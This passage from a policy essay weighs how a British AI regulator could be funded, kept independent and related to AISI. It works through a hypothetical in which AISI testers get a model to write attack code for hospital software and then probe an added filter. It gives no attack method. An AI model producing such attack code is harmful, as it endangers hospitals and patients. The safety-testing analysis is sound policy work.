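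Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, so a British authority would have to rely largely on controlling access to the British market. Suppose the £10 billion developer earns 4% of its revenue in Britain. A two-week launch delay would cost it about £15 million if it applied only in Britain and about £385 million if it applied worldwide. The developer would presumably accept the British delay and launch on time everywhere else.

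British customers would then be safe from the model's mistakes, but criminals abroad could still use it against British targets. The Regulator has an easier task, because unreliable forensic evidence causes harm in English and Welsh courts, which can refuse to admit it.

Chinese models with published weights are even harder to control. Writing about American policy in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for managing their risks through the same mandatory safety testing as any other model. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality. If a model fails, the authority could order British companies to stop offering it, but it couldn't stop individuals from running their own copies.

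### Money and independence

The Home Office funds the Regulator and also runs its own forensic work. An AI authority's sponsor would face a similar conflict of interest, since the British government buys AI, promotes the industry and hopes it will bring growth. A minister who had just announced a developer's investment in Britain might not welcome an order against that developer's newest model.

There are also few developers, and experts move between them and the government. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research. In September 2026, after Anthropic appointed him to a global lobbying role, he intended to remain ARIA's chair. In a House of Commons letter, Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made. ARIA doesn't regulate AI, but an authority that hired from the same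 small group of experts would need firm rules on outside jobs and on how soon its staff could join a developer.

A government grant would expose the authority to the kind of pressure Bailey faced when he had to negotiate with the Home Office for the money to finish an investigation. A levy on developers would be steadier, and developers couldn't take their business elsewhere, as laboratories that pay fees to UKAS can. But if a company that paid 40% of the levy left the British market, the authority would lose 40% of its income.

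A reasonable compromise would be a levy set by a published formula, with the Treasury making up any shortfall. The authority would also need a reserve for investigations that it could spend without asking a minister. These funding arrangements would cost little by the AI industry's standards. The Regulator's experience suggests that Parliament should settle them in the Act rather than leave them to a later agreement that may take years.

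A levy could also burden new companies. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Lord Young of Acton warned that regulation favours established firms that can afford compliance departments (Hansard, 2026). Small forensic providers had the same problem with accreditation. The levy could avoid this by exempting developers below a certain size, unless they train a frontier model.

### AISI or a separate regulator

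The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single, independent AI regulator, established by law. It would write codes of practice, monitor harm, take complaints and punish wrongdoing. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". Parliament would set broad principles, and the codes would supply the detail because they are quicker to update.

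Peers were divided in the June debate. Lord Harper opposed a single regulator and preferred a short Act that would require existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties to promote growth. He feared a repeat of the Online Safety Act, with Parliament still discussing the law seven years later. His approach would be quick, but existing regulators mostly oversee the use of AI in their own fields, so a model could be dangerous before any of them had a reason to look at it.

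Lord Young saw no need for a new regulator either. He argued that Anthropic had sent its Mythos model to AISI for testing because companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. Three months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, so the incentive isn't reliable.

Lord Tarassenko wanted to make AISI an independent statutory body. He warned that a future government could close it overnight because it is only a unit inside a department. Under his proposal, AISI would test models and advise on whether to ban AI designed by other AI systems, but ministers would decide. His private member's bill was not drawn in the ballot. The Regulator got his powers through a private member's bill from Darren Jones, who was drawn in a similar ballot.

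The best argument for giving AISI the powers is that it already has the technical experts. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and recruiting top technical talent into government at lower pay than companies offer. A new regulator would have to compete for the same experts or rely on AISI's findings. Warnings can also get lost between two bodies, as they did between UKAS and the Regulator over Synlab.

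On the other hand, developers might show AISI less if it could also punish them. AISI would have to judge whether its own tests justified an order. It also needs outside supervision, as the incident during its testing of Mythos 5 showed.

A separate regulator seems the better choice, as long as the law requires AISI to report serious findings to it at once and lets it commission tests from AISI. The regulator could then stay small. Developers would know in advance which findings AISI had to report, and could still discuss minor faults with AISI in confidence.

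The regulator proposed by the human rights committee would also handle complaints about issues like unfair hiring software. That work is important, but it could crowd out urgent decisions about frontier models unless a specialist team had its own budget.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Ministers could still set the limits of acceptable risk in public, while the regulator decided whether a particular model had exceeded them. This would make it harder for a minister to protect a favoured company from enforcement.

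### A hazard found one week before release

Suppose an American developer with a London office plans to release a model worldwide on a Monday. A week earlier, AISI's testers get the model to write working attack code for hospital software in six of 40 attempts. The developer replies that it has since added a filter, and that its own staff then tried 200 times and failed each time. Both results may be accurate, because AISI tested the version without the filter.

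Under voluntary access, AISI asks for the filtered version and two more weeks. The developer sends the new version on Wednesday but keeps its release date. By Friday the testers have tried 20 times to get past the filter and failed each time. Even if the filter fails one time in 20, they would have a 36% chance of seeing no failures, so they can't say that the model is safe.

AISI can still warn the hospitals' security teams, and the AI minister can telephone the company. Developers often respond to warnings, as OpenAI did over the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but this one trusts its own tests and has a rival about to launch. AISI could publish its doubts, but that might help attackers, and AISI might lose access to the next model. The process stalls because only the developer can change the release date.

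Now suppose a British regulator has powers modelled on the 2021 Act. AISI's results give it grounds to demand the developer's test records on Tuesday, and the developer can't refuse by citing confidentiality. The records show that its staff used a standard list of prompts and none of AISI's methods, so their 200 failures prove little. AISI could not have compelled the developer to disclose this. But the regulator may be unable to get the filtered model itself, because the Act covers documents and information, and a developer could argue that a working model is neither.

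On Thursday the regulator wants to issue an order, but the Act requires it to believe that the developer *is* creating a substantial risk, and the model isn't on sale yet. If the regulator waits until Monday, when the model goes on sale, it will be on firmer legal ground but too late to prevent the release.

If Parliament has amended that wording, the regulator can ban the model in Britain until the developer has tested the filter against AISI's methods. The developer appeals on Friday, but the ban stays in force over the weekend. A company with staff and assets in London would probably obey, because it could be fined for contempt if it defied a court injunction.

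On Monday the developer releases the model everywhere except Britain. British customers can't buy it, but a criminal in another country can use it to attack a British hospital. If the developer has published the weights, people in Britain can download them within hours, and the tribunal's eventual decision will make little difference.

The filter may also turn out to work. British customers would then have waited for nothing, and the developer could fairly complain that the regulator had acted on tests of an old version. A duty to hand over the final model 30 days before release would make this mistake less likely, because AISI could test the filter hundreds of times before anyone had to decide.

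It would not help if the developer still disagreed and launched abroad. The British government would then have to persuade the American government to intervene. American officials could act within days, as they did against Anthropic, but they would decide for themselves whether the danger to British hospitals was serious enough.
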